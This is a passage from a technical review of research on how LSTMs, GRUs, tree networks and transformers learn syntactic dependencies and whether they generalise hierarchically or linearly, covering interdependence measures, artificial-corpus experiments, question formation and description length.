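Saphra and Lopez turned the method into a measure of how much two words, or two spans of words, depend on each other. Call the spans A and B. When only A is in focus, the products of A's and B's contributions fall into $\gamma$. The same happens when only B is in focus. When both are in focus together, these products fall into $\beta$. Subtracting the two separate contributions from the joint one therefore leaves what A and B contribute only in combination. Decompositional Interdependence, or DI, is the size of this remainder relative to the joint contribution:

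$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A \cup B} - (h_A + h_B) \rVert}{\lVert h_{A \cup B} \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. For example, let $h_A$ be (1, 0), $h_B$ be (0, 1) and the joint contribution $h_{A \cup B}$ be (1.5, 1). The separate contributions add up to (1, 1), so the remainder is (0.5, 0), with length 0.5. The joint contribution has length √3.25, or about 1.80, so DI is 0.5 / 1.80 ≈ 0.28. If the joint contribution were (1, 1), DI would be 0.

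Saphra and Lopez applied this to English by training a one-layer LSTM with 400 units on Wikipedia text and measuring DI between pairs of words in sentences with annotated dependency trees. These trees link each word to the word it modifies, and the syntactic distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the".

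Words close together in a sentence generally have higher DI, whatever their grammatical relation, so Saphra and Lopez compared only pairs separated by the same number of words. They also analyzed words such as nouns and adjectives separately from words such as determiners and prepositions, because the latter make the next word easier to predict. Within these groups, DI broadly fell as syntactic distance grew. The trend was clearer for words further apart in the sentence, perhaps because fewer non-syntactic effects operate at that range.

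The pattern extends to at least some transformers. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measures interaction in a related way, by replacing words with padding and calculating how far their joint effect on the prediction differs from the sum of their separate effects. In both GPT-2 and BERT, every statistically significant correlation between interaction and syntactic distance was negative, again with distance in words held fixed. The correlations were stronger in BERT, which uses the words on both sides of the gap it fills, than in GPT-2, which processes text from left to right like a language-modelling LSTM.

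The implications of high DI for composition are less clear. Saphra and Lopez expect high DI within an idiom such as "piece of cake", because its meaning does not follow from its parts, but also between a noun and its modifier, where the meaning does follow from the parts. Zero DI does not prove that a network composes words according to the tree either, since a network that just added up its words, regardless of their arrangement, would have zero DI for every pair. So DI can help locate where a network combines words, but it does not show whether the network applies a general rule or has memorised the combination.

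It is unclear how far such measures can be trusted. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks on artificial languages until they made no errors, which meant the networks must have learned the grammar. They then checked whether different measures of interaction gave the highest scores to the symbols that the grammar links. Some measures did under particular settings, but results varied widely, and success on the artificial languages did not reliably carry over to English. Jumelet and Zuidema did not test DI, so its accuracy at identifying these links is unknown.

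### The either/or experiments

DI describes a finished network. To find out how long dependencies arise, Saphra and Lopez built an artificial corpus around a rule modelled on "either … or". The corpus contains one million symbols, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000. At 1,000 places they inserted an opening symbol, then a scaffold of $k$ symbols, then a closing symbol. With $k = 3$ and brackets for the opening and closing symbols, a stretch of the corpus might look like this:

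```
51  (  407  12  880  )  96  733
```

The opening symbol always predicts the closing one, whatever comes between them. A scaffold, one of 100 random phrases, fills the gap, and each phrase is used this way ten times. In one version of the corpus, these phrases appear nowhere else, so they are unfamiliar. In the other, each phrase also appears 1,000 times outside the gap, often enough for the network to memorise it. An LSTM with 200 units was trained on each version.

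If the network builds long dependencies out of short phrases, a familiar scaffold should help it learn the rule linking the two symbols, but the network should then rely on that scaffold to apply the rule. If it learns the link independently of the scaffold, a familiar scaffold should make no difference, and the network should be able to apply the rule with any scaffold.

On test sequences with scaffolds from the training data, the network learned to predict the closing symbol sooner if those familiar scaffolds had also appeared elsewhere in training. This advantage may not have lasted. In an earlier draft, *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020), Saphra and Lopez report that this network's performance peaked lower than that of the network trained with unfamiliar scaffolds, and that it declined with overtraining.

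The network trained with familiar scaffolds never learned to predict the closing symbol reliably in test sequences with new, random scaffolds. It might have memorised each opening symbol and scaffold as a single string and learned nothing about the opening symbol itself. To check, Saphra and Lopez used contextual decomposition to isolate the opening symbol's contribution to the prediction. Even with new scaffolds, that contribution favoured the closing symbol at the right position, and did so earlier in training than in the other network. So the network had learned something about the opening symbol, but other parts of its state kept that knowledge from determining the prediction.

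They then added the scaffold's symbols to the focus one by one, with $k = 8$. In the network trained with unfamiliar scaffolds, the opening symbol alone made the closing symbol highly probable. In the other network, the probability rose substantially with each further symbol, up to the end of the scaffold. The scaffold by itself cannot explain this rise, because the closing symbol follows a familiar phrase in only ten of the phrase's 1,010 occurrences in the corpus, or about 1%. An unfamiliar phrase is a far better clue, because the closing symbol always follows it.

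The last measurement, DI between the opening symbol and the scaffold, was much higher in the network trained with familiar scaffolds and increased throughout training. Saphra and Lopez concluded that the LSTM builds the long dependency out of the phrase inside it rather than learning the dependency separately.

### Other explanations of the scaffold results

The faster learning has another possible explanation, which Saphra and Lopez discuss themselves. To link the closing symbol to the opening one, training must send an error signal back through every step of the scaffold. In a simple recurrent network, the signal $g_k$ that arrives $k$ steps earlier is

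$$g_k = g_0 \, D_1 D_2 \cdots D_k$$

where $g_0$ is the signal at the closing symbol and each factor $D$ measures how much one hidden state affects the next. The scaffold's own symbols also produce errors, and because the network uses the same weights at every step, all these errors feed into the same update. A symbol drawn at random from 1,000 costs even a perfect predictor an average error of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Eight such symbols cost about 55, and their error signals can drown out the one from the closing symbol. In a memorised phrase, most symbols after the first cost almost nothing. The network could therefore learn the rule faster simply because there is less noise in the gradient, without using the phrase as a building block. Saphra and Lopez confirmed that gradients were smaller in familiar scaffolds.

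They use DI to decide between the two explanations. Less gradient noise would account for the speed, but it doesn't obviously explain why the opening symbol and the scaffold should become so interdependent, or why the network should fail when the scaffold is new. This is a fair argument that something besides the gradient is involved, but it does not establish that the interdependence caused the faster learning. Less noise could have produced the speed, while the network came to depend on the scaffolds separately, because nothing in its training discouraged this. A more direct test would be to leave the scaffold's symbols out of the training error in both versions of the corpus. If familiar scaffolds still helped, gradient noise from within the scaffold could not be the reason.

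The two corpora differ in predictability as well as in their scaffolds. With $k = 8$, the additional copies of the 100 phrases take up 800,000 symbols. If the corpus stays at one million symbols, most of the familiar version is phrases the network can memorise, whereas the unfamiliar version is almost entirely random. Any effect of this difference in predictability would therefore look like an effect of familiar scaffolds.

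It is also uncertain whether a memorised chunk is a constituent. The scaffolds are random strings with no internal parts, so the structure has only one level of nesting. A constituent can also be replaced by other phrases of the same type. Someone who knows "either Socrates is mortal or not" can put almost any clause after "either". The network could not handle new random strings in place of its scaffolds, but that test was perhaps unfair. The only rule that works there is to expect the closing symbol after exactly $k$ other symbols, which is a linear rule. A learner that expected the closing symbol at the end of a phrase would fail, because nothing in a random string marks where it ends.

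A better test would use phrases that are familiar from the rest of the corpus but never appeared as scaffolds in training. A network should predict the closing symbol after any of these phrases if it treats familiar phrases as a type, but not if it has only memorised which phrases go with the opening symbol. Saphra and Lopez's two test sets cannot distinguish these cases, because one contained the scaffolds from training and the other contained random ones.

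High DI does not show that the network combines phrases into larger ones, since a much simpler mechanism could produce it. Suppose one unit is active after an opening symbol and another is active at the last symbol of a familiar phrase. If the network predicts the closing symbol only when both are active, the opening symbol and the phrase will interact strongly, although the network has not combined them. The network would still be using short patterns to learn a long one, but this would be weak evidence of compositional representations.

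The experiments also provide little evidence about architecture. Saphra and Lopez trained only LSTMs, so bottom-up learning might be a property of LSTMs, of recurrent networks or of gradient training in general. In the earlier draft, they acknowledge that it is unclear whether the progression from short to long comes from the model or from the hierarchical structure of its data, and they cite evidence that transformers also build long connections after short ones. They did vary the data, and the same LSTM learned to depend on the scaffold in one corpus and on the opening symbol alone in the other.

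The results nonetheless show an inductive bias. The familiar corpus fits both a rule that uses only the opening symbol and a narrower one that also requires a known phrase, and the LSTM ended up closer to the narrower one. Whether it does the same with English is an open question. Saphra and Lopez note that natural phrases are predictable because of their structure, whereas the scaffolds in their experiments can be predicted only by memorising them.

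### Short examples and the training of gates

In *The RNN Homunculus*, Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026) directly tested whether recurrent networks need short dependencies to learn long ones. They gave networks sequences with an informative symbol at each end and random filler in between. Both informative symbols came from the same pair, either 0 and 1 or 2 and 3. The network had to report which pair they came from and whether they were equal. The last symbol reveals the pair, so a network that has forgotten the first one can still score 50% by guessing whether the two are equal.

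The SRN, GRU and LSTM all solved the task when the sequences were short. As the sequences grew longer, the SRN failed first, but the GRU and LSTM also dropped to about 50%. Fan and colleagues then moved both informative symbols into the last ten positions in a fifth of the training examples, keeping the sequence length the same. After this change, the GRU and LSTM stayed at about 90% or higher on average, even though every test example had its informative symbols at the two ends. The SRN remained near 50% on long sequences, even with 24 units instead of 10.

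An open forget gate lets an error signal travel back through an LSTM almost undiminished, which is the usual explanation for why LSTMs can learn long dependencies. But a gate must first learn to stay open, and the signal that trains it has to travel back along the same path. Fan and colleagues show this most simply for a reduced version of the GRU whose gates depend only on the current input. There, each step back multiplies the signal by the share of the old state that the gate keeps. After 99 steps, about $10^{-30}$ of the signal is left if the gates keep half of the old state, and more than a third is left if they keep 99%. In short examples, the informative symbols are near the end, where the signal is still strong. Because a network uses the same gate weights at every position, what it learns from short examples also applies to long sequences.

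Measurements from individual training runs fit this account. A GRU trained only on long examples, each with 100 symbols and just one informative pair, reached about 70% accuracy on its training data but stayed at chance on new examples. The largest gradients at the start of the sequence were around $10^{-12}$. In a run with 40% short examples, they were between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. That network at first improved only on its training data, but after 55 to 60 passes its accuracy on new long examples rose rapidly to 100%. Its gates had learned to keep the old state at filler symbols and update it at informative ones. Fan and colleagues did not isolate the causal role of either the gradients or the gate values.

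Some of what the gates learned for one pair carried over to the other. When only the pair 2 and 3 had short examples, the GRU and the LSTM also improved on the pair 0 and 1, to roughly 70–85% on longer sequences. Both pairs had the same filler, so a network that had learned to ignore it for one pair could also ignore it for the other.

Karpathy and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2015. One unit in their LSTM tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks, in one case for about 230 characters, although error signals in training could travel back only 100. They guessed that the unit had developed on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones.

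In this task, neither the architecture nor the data is enough by itself. The GRU and the LSTM needed the short examples, but the SRN did not benefit from them. Mamba and xLSTM, a modern extension of the LSTM, needed them less. They averaged above 80% after training on long examples alone, though some runs failed, and Fan and colleagues do not know why these models learn more reliably. Natural text may also provide short examples, since most English subjects are close to their verbs. But Fan and colleagues did not test natural language, and their networks had very few units.

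Their task also has no nested phrases, and its short examples follow the same rule as the long ones over a smaller distance. This probably explains why short patterns helped generalisation here and hurt it in the either/or experiments. The gates learn from short examples of the rule to skip whatever comes in between, whereas a network trained with a familiar scaffold learns about the words in between and comes to depend on them. Saphra and Lopez concluded from their own result that ordering training data by length may be a poor idea. They cite work on machine translation in which such schedules improved early performance but did worse than randomly ordered data after further training.

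## The same ambiguous data given to different architectures

The either/or corpus and Fan and colleagues' sequences contained no nested phrases, so neither could show whether an architecture makes a network more likely to learn rules about phrases than rules about word order. To test this, researchers have trained different architectures on the same ambiguous English-like sentences, then tested them on sentences where the two kinds of rules produce different outputs.

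McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained 1,200 networks to turn statements into questions. They used SRNs, GRUs and LSTMs, each with and without attention, and 100 seeds for every combination. Only the GRU with attention showed a strong preference for moving the main clause's auxiliary rather than the first one. The data also mattered, because all six architectures chose the main auxiliary more often when the auxiliaries agreed with their subjects ("do", "does") than when they did not ("can", "will"). McCoy and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recover a sentence's main auxiliary and its fourth word from a network's final encoding of the sentence. The classifiers could recover both from the LSTMs and the GRU without attention, but they were poor at recovering the fourth word from the GRU with attention. That GRU may therefore have generalised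 better because it ignored word order, rather than because it encoded more about the tree.

### Two tasks and what the training data withhold

In 2020, McCoy and colleagues extended the comparison to more architectures and a second task. In the first task, question formation, the network reads a statement followed by a marker that tells it either to copy the statement or to turn it into a question. The two rules disagree when a relative clause on the subject contains its own auxiliary:

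| | |
|---|---|
| Statement | Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle. |
| Hierarchical rule: move the main clause's auxiliary | Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? |
| Linear rule: move the first auxiliary | Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? |

The training set has 100,000 examples and never asks for a question from a statement of this kind:

| Relative clause | Example | Copying | Question |
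|---|---|---|---|
| None | the newts do see my yak | included | included |
| On the object | the newts do see my yak who does fly | included | included |
| On the subject | the newts who don't fly do see my yak | included | withheld |

The copying examples with a relative clause on the subject are included to expose the network to such sentences. Questions with a relative clause on the object rule out a third possibility, that questions are formed by moving the last auxiliary.

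The second task is tense reinflection, in which the network puts a past-tense sentence into the present or copies it unchanged. English past-tense verbs such as "swam" have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the network has to work out the present-tense verb's number from the rest of the sentence. Given "my zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule (agree with the subject) produces "swims", and the linear rule (agree with the nearest noun) produces "swim". The training data includes changes to the present tense only for sentences where both rules give the same answer.

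The second task is a check on the first. A network might move the main auxiliary because of a quirk of the question data, such as which short word sequences are common. A general preference for hierarchy should show up in both tasks.

### How the networks were scored

Most networks rarely produced a withheld question without errors. They cut sentences short or confused similar words, errors that reveal little about the rule they had learned. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word of each question, the auxiliary that the network moved. They excluded sentences whose two auxiliaries were identical, and those with one singular and one plural auxiliary, because the subject's number would reveal the answer. For nearly all architectures, over 98% of first words were one of the sentence's two auxiliaries, so a low score means the network followed the linear rule. In tense reinflection,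 the score is the share of sentences with the correct main verb.

A network can get the first word of a question right and still form the question incorrectly. In the 2018 experiments, the GRU with attention turned "his newt who can giggle could swim" into questions such as "could his newt who giggle could swim", putting the second auxiliary in front but deleting the first. This type of error made up 24% of its output on withheld questions, while 3% had the right auxiliary in front and the right one deleted. The psycholinguists Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama never observed this error in children. Another 21% of the output kept both auxiliaries in place, as in "could his newt who can giggle could swim", a common mistake among children learning English. A high first-word score is therefore better evidence that a network can identify the main auxiliary than that it has learned how English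 forms questions.

### Nine recurrent architectures

All the networks have two parts. An encoder reads the input sentence, and a decoder starts from the encoder's final state and produces the output one word at a time. Without attention, that final state is all the decoder knows about the input. With attention, the decoder also receives a weighted sum of the encoder's states at every step $i$:

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_i[j] \, E_j$$

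Here $E_j$ is the encoder's state after word $j$, and $\alpha_i[j]$ is the weight on that state. In location-based attention, the weights depend only on the decoder's own state and perhaps its last output word. In content-based attention, each weight $\alpha_i[j]$ also depends on $E_j$.

McCoy and colleagues trained every combination of three recurrent designs and three kinds of attention with 100 seeds. The median scores on the generalisation sets were:

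| Task | Network | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | SRN | – | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| | GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| | LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Tense reinflection | SRN | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | GRU | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | LSTM | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The SRN without attention has no score because it failed on ordinary test sentences, mostly by confusing words of the same part of speech.

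On question formation, two architectures preferred the hierarchical rule: the GRU with location-based attention and the SRN with content-based attention. No single component explains this, because changing from location-based to content-based attention raised the SRN's score but sharply lowered the GRU's. The SRN with location-based attention was close to a tie, moving the first auxiliary 45% of the time and the main one 43%.

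On tense reinflection, every network that had learned the task almost always followed the linear rule. The GRU with location-based attention fell from 0.78 on question formation to 0.00. Its tendency to move the main auxiliary in questions therefore did not come from a general preference for hierarchy, and McCoy and colleagues do not know what caused it.

Scores also varied widely between seeds, which the medians don't show. For the SRN with content-based attention, they ranged from 0.17 to 0.90. In the 2018 experiments, one LSTM with attention was almost always right, although most networks of the same design scored near zero. The learning rate and hidden state size also seemed able to change which rule a network followed, but McCoy and colleagues found no pattern in these effects.

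### Bounding the LSTM's cell state

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the gap between the GRU and the LSTM had to do with the LSTM's unbounded cell state, which lets it count. They built an LSTM with a bounded cell by changing one line:

$$c_t = \frac{f_t}{f_t + i_t} \circ c_{t-1} + \frac{i_t}{f_t + i_t} \circ v_t$$

The two fractions add up to 1, so the new value is a weighted average of the old value and the candidate, as in a GRU. They also did the reverse, giving a GRU a separate input gate so that its state could grow. With location-based attention, the median scores on question formation were:

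| | Bounded | Unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.78 (standard) | 0.54 |
| LSTM | 0.43 | 0.05 (standard) |

Both changes had the effect McCoy and colleagues expected, and the effect was large in the LSTM. But the bounded LSTM still followed the linear rule more often than not, and the unbounded GRU scored far above the standard LSTM, so the bound explains only part of the difference. A bound is also not enough for a high score, because the standard GRU without attention is bounded and scored 0.01.

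The modified LSTM differs from the standard one in more than its bound. If both gates are at 0.1, a standard LSTM erases most of the old value and writes little of the new one. The modified LSTM divides each gate by their sum, 0.2, so it keeps half the old value and adds half the new one. It therefore can't clear its cell by setting both gates low. The result shows that a low-level change to the gates can alter a network's syntactic bias. It is weaker evidence that counting is the reason, because McCoy and colleagues did not measure whether the networks counted words.

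### An LSTM with ordered neurons

*Ordered Neurons* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the ordered-neurons LSTM, or ON-LSTM, which, unlike these designs, is based on phrases. It was designed to favour hierarchical structure without receiving any trees. When a large constituent ends, all the smaller ones inside it must have ended too. The ON-LSTM imitates this by ranking the entries of its cell state. To erase a high-ranking entry, it must also erase every entry below it. High-ranking entries can then hold information about a whole clause while low-ranking ones change every word or two.

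The ranking comes from a function called cumax, which computes a set of positive numbers that add up to 1 and then takes their running total. For example, (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0). The network uses cumax to compute a master forget gate $\tilde f_t$, whose values rise from the lowest-ranking entry to the highest. One minus another cumax gives a master input gate $\tilde i_t$, whose values fall. These two gates modify the LSTM's ordinary gates $f_t$ and $i_t$:

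$$\omega_t = \tilde f_t \circ \tilde i_t$$
$$\hat f_t = f_t \circ \omega_t + (\tilde f_t - \omega_t)$$
$$\hat i_t = i_t \circ \omega_t + (\tilde i_t - \omega_t)$$
$$c_t = \hat f_t \circ c_{t-1} + \hat i_t \circ v_t$$

The effect is easiest to see if the master gates are exactly 0 or 1. In a cell with six entries, one step might look like this:

| Entries | Master forget gate | Master input gate | Result |
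|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (lowest) | 0 | 1 | The new candidate replaces the old value |
| 3–4 | 1 | 1 | The ordinary gates decide |
| 5–6 (highest) | 1 | 0 | The old value stays |

In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", a network could store "the cabinet" in the lowest entries and overwrite them at "are", while higher entries keep information about the whole sentence.

Shen and colleagues trained an ON-LSTM to predict the next word, then used the network's master forget gate to derive a tree for each sentence. They split the sentence at the word where the network erased the most, then split each piece the same way. Trees from the second of the network's three layers had an average F1 score of 47.7 against linguists' trees. Random trees scored 18.4, and trees that always split off the first word scored 39.8. The ON-LSTM was somewhat better than a standard LSTM at agreement across an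 object relative clause (57% versus 52%), but slightly worse at most short-distance agreement.

This design made almost no difference on the ambiguous tasks. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 ON-LSTMs without attention, and the median score was 0.05 on both question formation and tense reinflection, compared with 0.02 and 0.04 for standard LSTMs without attention. The ON-LSTMs had learned the training tasks, getting 93% and 95% of ordinary test sentences completely correct, but they followed the linear rules.

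One possible reason is that the ON-LSTM was never much more hierarchical than a standard LSTM. Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, applied the same splitting procedure to the forget gates of a standard LSTM and obtained an F1 of 47.0, almost equal to the ON-LSTM's 47.7. The gap was wider on sentences of up to ten words, where the ON-LSTM scored 65.1 and the standard LSTM 60.1. They also proved that the procedure cannot produce some trees and that it favours those that branch to the right, as English trees tend to. With a mirror-image version that favours left-branching trees, the standard LSTM's score fell to 33.8. The good scores therefore depended partly on the splitting procedure.

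A similar attempt with transformers also had little success. Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, studied a transformer that groups neighbouring words and restricts attention to words in the same group. The groups grow from layer to layer. After training on 51 million tokens of English, the model usually grouped a determiner with its noun before adding the verb, as linguists would. But in phrases like "the big dog", it grouped "the" with "big" first about 82% of the time, whereas standard analyses group "big" with "dog" first. It was only slightly better than ordinary transformers at detecting agreement errors when this required a hierarchical rule.

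### Networks that receive the correct tree

McCoy and colleagues next tested networks that are given each sentence's tree rather than having to discover it. A tree-structured encoder starts with the vectors for single words and combines them in the order that the tree dictates. For "my yak does giggle", it combines "my" with "yak" and "does" with "giggle", then combines the two results into one vector for the whole sentence. A GRU-style unit with learned weights combines each pair. The tree-structured decoder does the reverse, splitting the sentence vector into two, then splitting each of those, until it reaches the positions of single words.

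In such a network, the main auxiliary is only a few branches from the top of the tree, however long the subject is, while the auxiliary of a relative clause lies deeper, inside the subject. The median results on question formation, without attention, were:

| Encoder | Decoder | Ordinary test sentences fully correct | Generalisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Sequential | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Sequential | Tree | 0.00 | 0.90 |
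| Tree | Tree | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The full tree network also got 69% of the withheld questions completely right, while all the other networks were close to zero. It scored 0.94 on tense reinflection and was the only architecture that preferred the hierarchical rule on both tasks.

The network with only a tree encoder scored 0.13. The score of 0.99 depended on the decoder's tree, which helps the network much more than it may seem. DuSell and Cotterell point out that the decoder's wiring follows the correct parse of the output. The tree for "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" has a place for an auxiliary inside the relative clause and none directly before "chuckle", so the network doesn't have to infer where an auxiliary is missing. This makes the 69% less impressive than it looks, but the 0.99 still reflects a real preference, because the network has to choose which auxiliary comes first.

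### What the controls rule out

McCoy and colleagues used unambiguous training data to check whether a tree network's architecture prevents it from learning the linear rule, which would make its preference for the hierarchical rule trivial. One version of each task included examples that only the hierarchical rule could explain, and another included examples that only the linear rule could. They trained 100 tree GRUs and 100 sequential GRUs on each version. On questions, both types reached 100% first-word accuracy whichever rule the data supported. On tense, the tree networks chose the correct main verb 99% of the time and the sequential ones 91%, again for either rule. Both kinds of network can therefore learn either rule, and they differ on ambiguous data in which rule they prefer.

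The tree networks had two advantages, a tree-shaped architecture and information about the correct parse. McCoy and colleagues tested each advantage separately. Some tree networks received wrong trees that always branched to the right, so that "my yak does giggle" was split into "my" and "yak does giggle", then "yak" and "does giggle", and so on. Some sequential GRUs received the correct parse as brackets written into the input and output sentences.

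| Network | Question formation | Tense reinflection |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, plain sentences | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Sequential, correct brackets | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Tree, right-branching trees | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Tree, correct trees | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The results with wrong trees rule out the idea that any tree-shaped computation produces a hierarchical preference. The results with brackets show that adding parse information to the text is not enough to give this GRU one, although it did raise the GRU's score on questions considerably. The comparison is not entirely fair to the sequential network, because brackets make every sentence much longer and a GRU without attention has to compress the whole sentence into one state. Networks with attention would have been less affected by this problem, but McCoy and colleagues did not report results for them on bracketed input.

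The last control concerns the rest of the language. Children learn many constructions at once, and even if questions are ambiguous, other constructions might show that English is hierarchical. McCoy and colleagues trained sequential GRUs without attention on both tasks together, with one task ambiguous and the other clearly hierarchical. The scores on the ambiguous task were:

| Training | Questions ambiguous | Tense ambiguous |
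|---|---|---|
| One task alone | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Both tasks | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Both tasks, with auxiliaries in the tense sentences | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Clear evidence in one task had little effect on the other until McCoy and colleagues made the sentences more alike by using "does giggle" instead of "giggles" in the tense task. The score on tense then rose to 0.99. The network could have learned the agreement rule directly from the question data, which include statements for copying, such as "my zebras by the yak do read", where the auxiliary agrees with the subject and not the nearest noun. It therefore probably did not apply a lesson about questions to tense. In the other direction, the score on questions stayed at 0.01, and the tense data contain no questions of the withheld kind. These results count against the idea that a sequential network will infer from one hierarchical construction that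 another must be hierarchical too, at least when it has only two constructions to learn from.

### Later tests of the same architectures

Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, repeated both tasks with GRUs, LSTMs and encoder-decoder transformers, with ten seeds each. No recurrent architecture preferred the hierarchical rule on either task. On questions, a GRU with a form of content-based attention had a median of 32.9%, and the transformers had 0.03%, with almost no variation between seeds.

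Petty and Frank also added two tasks. In one, the network had to negate sentences such as "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing", and every architecture put "not" in the first clause instead of the main one. In the other, it had to translate sentences into logical formulas. In the correct formula for "The boy by the king sees himself", the boy sees the boy, whereas a linear rule would link "himself" to the nearest noun before the verb, "king". LSTMs without attention gave the hierarchical answer in a median of 65.8% of cases, more than any other architecture. The same design had scored 0.02 on McCoy and colleagues' questions, so it would be wrong to say that LSTMs have a general linear bias or that some GRUs have a general hierarchical one.

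How a network is trained can matter as much as its design. McCoy and colleagues, like Petty and Frank, computed the training error only from the output sentence. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) reports that two-layer GRUs trained this way on the question data did not generalise hierarchically, but that they did when they had to predict every word of the statement as well as the question, as a language model does. Transformers behaved similarly, averaging about 75% over five seeds. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical grammar is the simplest explanation of all the words together, even if the linear rule is the simplest way to pick the first word of a question.

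It is unclear how far this extends to other recurrent networks. DuSell and Cotterell trained SRNs and LSTMs of about 200,000 parameters as language models on the same task, and neither learned to produce the ordinary test sentences reliably. The LSTMs gave the main auxiliary and the first auxiliary the same average probability, 0.497. DuSell and Cotterell attribute the failure to the lack of attention, without which the network must copy a whole sentence from a single fixed-size state.

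Ahuja and colleagues also suspected that one of their transformers did well on tense reinflection without learning a hierarchical rule. The subject's noun is always the first noun in these sentences, so a network could get "my zebra by the yaks swims" right by matching the verb to the first noun. This possibility does not affect the results for the sequential networks of McCoy and colleagues, which failed the test. It slightly weakens the evidence from the tree network's 0.94, although that network also passed the test on questions, where no such shortcut is available.

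### Correct trees and children's input

McCoy and colleagues concluded that every architectural factor they tested could change how a network generalised, but that only building correct trees into the computation produced a consistent hierarchical bias. This partly supports Elman and colleagues' proposal in *Rethinking Innateness* that syntactic preferences emerge from low-level wiring. Gates and attention changed which rule the networks preferred for questions, but no such change led to the hierarchical rule on both tasks.

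The conclusion is well supported for the networks they trained, but it does not show that correct trees are necessary. Ahuja and colleagues' GRUs learned the hierarchical rule for questions without correct trees, although that evidence covers only one task. DuSell and Cotterell also had some success with transformers that contain a stack.

McCoy and colleagues inferred that human learners' preference for hierarchy requires explicit reference to hierarchical structure, including some bias about which trees to build. Children need not be born knowing the trees of English, though. They might work out basic phrases from the rhythm and melody of speech or from what sentences mean, and then use those phrases when they start to learn questions.

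McCoy and colleagues caution that children may be more inclined than neural networks to treat different constructions alike, in which case learning many constructions at once could help them even though it did little for the GRUs. They add that some researchers think children do hear sentences that only the hierarchical rule explains, whereas the training data had none. The networks also learned from text alone, without intonation or the situations in which people speak. With input closer to a child's, a more general bias might be enough. But McCoy and colleagues note that extra information can also make learning harder, so the networks' task may have been easier than the child's.

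## What networks infer from one to four training examples

The question-formation networks had 100,000 training examples, so a quirk of those sentences could have favoured one rule for reasons unrelated to syntax. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, removed most of the training data's influence by training networks on as little as one example. Many rules fit a single example. Someone who knows only that f(3) = 6 might expect f(4) to be 6 if the function is constant, 7 if it adds 3, or 8 if it doubles.

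Kharitonov and Chaabouni compared LSTMs with and without attention, transformers, and convolutional networks, which here processed a window of three neighbouring symbols at a time. All were encoder-decoder networks with one layer, and they trained each with 100 seeds.

### Four ambiguous tasks

Shortened versions of the four tasks look like this:

| Task | Training data | Test input | Possible answers |
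|---|---|---|---|
| Count or memorise | aaa → bbb | aaaa | bbbb (count) or bbb (memorise) |
| Add or multiply | aaa → bbbbbb | aaaa | seven b's (add 3), eight (double) or six (memorise) |
| Hierarchical or linear | aabaa → b, aaaaa → a, bbabb → a, bbbbb → b | aaabaaa | b (the middle symbol) or a (the third symbol) |
| Compose or memorise | x → X, y → Y, thrice x → XXX | thrice y | YYY (compose) or Y (memorise) |

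In the third task, each pair of outer symbols encloses everything between them, so the middle symbol is the most deeply nested. The training strings had four symbols on each side of the middle one, and the test strings had between two and six. The fourth task needs more data than the others. Its training set contained 40 symbols on their own and 6, 24 or 36 of those symbols with "thrice".

### Perfect runs and description length

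One measure of a preference is the share of seeds whose networks follow a rule on every test input. This measure is easy to interpret but strict, since a network that makes one mistake counts the same as one that produces nonsense.

Description length can detect weaker preferences. It measures how hard a network finds it to predict the answers that a given rule would produce. After training on the original examples, the network assigns a probability to the rule's first new answer. It then trains again from the same starting weights with that answer included, predicts the next one, and so on. The description length is

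$$L = -\sum_{t=2}^{k} \log p_{t-1}(y_t \mid x_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the rule's answer to input $x_t$, and $p_{t-1}$ is the probability from the network trained on everything before step $t$. The original training data make up step 1. Suppose a network gives these probabilities to three new answers under each of two rules:

| Rule | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Description length |
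|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02 |
| Memorise | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.30 + 0.51 + 0.11 = 2.92 |

The lower total shows a preference for counting, even if the network would not have counted perfectly by itself. The total is measured in nats, the equivalent of bits for natural logarithms.

The name comes from data compression. An answer with probability $p$ can be sent in a message of length about $-\log p$, so $L$ is the length of the message needed to send all the answers to someone who has the inputs and trains an identical network. Blier and Ollivier's *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used this method to compress the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 2.1% of their original size.

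Description length combines a network's initial preference with the speed at which it learns. If a network gives one rule's answers probabilities of 0.1, 0.99 and 0.99, the description length is 2.32. Another rule's answers might get 0.3 each time, for a description length of 3.61, even though the network gave them a higher probability at first. Kharitonov and Chaabouni regard sensitivity to ease of learning as an advantage, but it means that a short description length does not always predict what a network will do before it sees more data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) still uses this code, but separates out the part due to learning by measuring how far the loss during training exceeds its final level. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) likewise studies the gap between this code length and that of the fully trained network.

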